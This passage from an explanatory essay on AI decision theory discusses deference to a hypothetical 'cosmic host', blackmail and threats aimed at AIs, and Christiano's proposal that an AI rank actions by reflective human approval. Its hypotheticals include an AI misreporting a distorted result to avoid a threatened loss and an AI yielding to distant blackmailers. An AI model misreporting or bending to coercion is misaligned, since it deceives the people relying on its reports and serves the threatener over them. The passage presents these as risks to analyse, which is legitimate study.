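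*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, lists five assumptions behind the argument: the host's members are rational in some recognizable sense, they can coordinate, they have stable preferences about the universe at large, those preferences give people reasons to act, and an AI can discover them. Advanced civilizations might instead be indifferent to one another, hide, or lie dormant until the universe is cooler and computation is more efficient. If, for illustration, each assumption has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there is about a 17% chance that all five are true. An AI could not defer to the host with any confidence at those odds, though it should still take the possibility into account.

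The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A rule isn't a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can easily enforce it. This distinction matters for an AI facing threats because a blackmailer could exploit its deference to powerful strangers. One test is whether the reason to comply would remain if nobody could punish disobedience. The traveller would still have a reason to leave the window open, but an AI that reported the distorted result to avoid a loss of 1,000 would no longer have a reason to report it.

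A designer might therefore let the AI consider the host's moral arguments but not its rewards and punishments. This would be difficult because modelling the host well enough to learn its moral views would probably also reveal what the host would do to those who disobeyed. For now, leaving the host out of the AI's reasoning altogether might sacrifice little. Bostrom concedes that one might think people can learn the host's moral views only through their own moral thinking when they have no direct communication with it. They can ask how an impartial observer would see a dispute without knowing whether any such observer exists.

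Early tests suggest that current language models don't readily adopt the host's point of view. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports that models stayed centred on human concerns even when their written principles encouraged a wider view. A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, warns that its samples are small and that the models may be matching patterns instead of reasoning. These results are weak evidence about what a much more capable AI would conclude.

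### Letting the extrapolation choose its own decision theory

If people would come to understand these questions better after reflection, the designers could leave the choice of decision theory to the extrapolation as well. Christiano proposes this in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Normally, an AI's utility function ranks possible worlds, and its decision theory determines what world to expect if it takes a given action. Christiano would rank the actions directly:

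$$U'(a)=\text{how good a person would judge action }a\text{ to be after ideal reflection}$$

The AI chooses the action with the highest expected $U'$. The reflecting person decides what "if" should mean, and the AI acts on its best guess about their judgement until it knows more.

The proposal is attractive because an AI may never repair a bad decision theory by itself. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) contrasts this with trouble understanding general relativity, which an AI should overcome as it becomes more capable. An AI whose prior makes it vulnerable to Pascal's mugging will, by default, want its copies to have the same prior. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* lists a bad attitude to infinity as another mistake that an AI might be unable to fix. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that an AI built to defer to human judgement could adopt whatever decision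 theory and prior people would endorse on reflection. Its builders would need the same techniques anyway to make it defer to human values.

The AI has to make decisions before it has an answer. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, anyone who delegates the choice of decision theory to a system must first trust it to make that choice. The AI needs a prior to calculate the expected value of $U'$, and a way to decide which arguments to examine and when to stop. Even CDT would need more work before it could serve as a temporary theory, because nobody has fully specified how an AI made of transistors should identify its own action in a model of the world.

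The modelled people's existing ways of making decisions can also affect which decision theory they endorse. Suppose a simulator threatens them with a loss of 1,000 if they endorse a theory under which they would refuse threats. Endorsing one under which they would yield means a loss of 10. If they think the chance of punishment is above 1%, those who already yield to threats will endorse yielding, and those who refuse threats will endorse refusing. Either group can then use the theory it endorsed to justify its choice, so the extrapolation may return the theory it started with.

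This circularity isn't always fatal, since people have often used flawed reasoning to find better ways of reasoning. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has suggested that an AI should use its superhuman computing power to do philosophy before relying on any particular decision theory. But he worries that it could make subtle philosophical mistakes, such as simulating another agent for so long that it weakens its own bargaining position. Yudkowsky has long doubted that an AI could reliably answer philosophical questions that its builders cannot. In his view, these questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, so extra computing power doesn't solve the problem.

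More recent work hasn't settled the question. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly, but acknowledges that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, discusses whether people must understand how philosophical reasoning works before they can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future.

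Christiano thinks the circularity matters less for an AI that judges each action separately by whether people would approve of it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that such an AI never has to commit to one decision theory, so it is unclear how much harm an early mistake would do. Christiano also wrote that blackmail and Pascal's mugging "don't seem to come up" for these AIs. That is plausible if the AI is predicting the reactions of ordinary people, who know too little to be good targets for distant blackmail.

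Keeping distant agents out of the AI's reasoning is less plausible for a full extrapolation. Christiano accepts that the reflecting person must be as wise as the AI, because otherwise they could not judge the consequences that the AI foresees. Someone that wise might also be able to model a distant blackmailer. The designers could avoid this problem by deciding in advance how the AI responds to threats and leaving everything else to reflection. But then a mother who would still pay her child's ransom after reflection would have no say in how the AI handles threats on her behalf.
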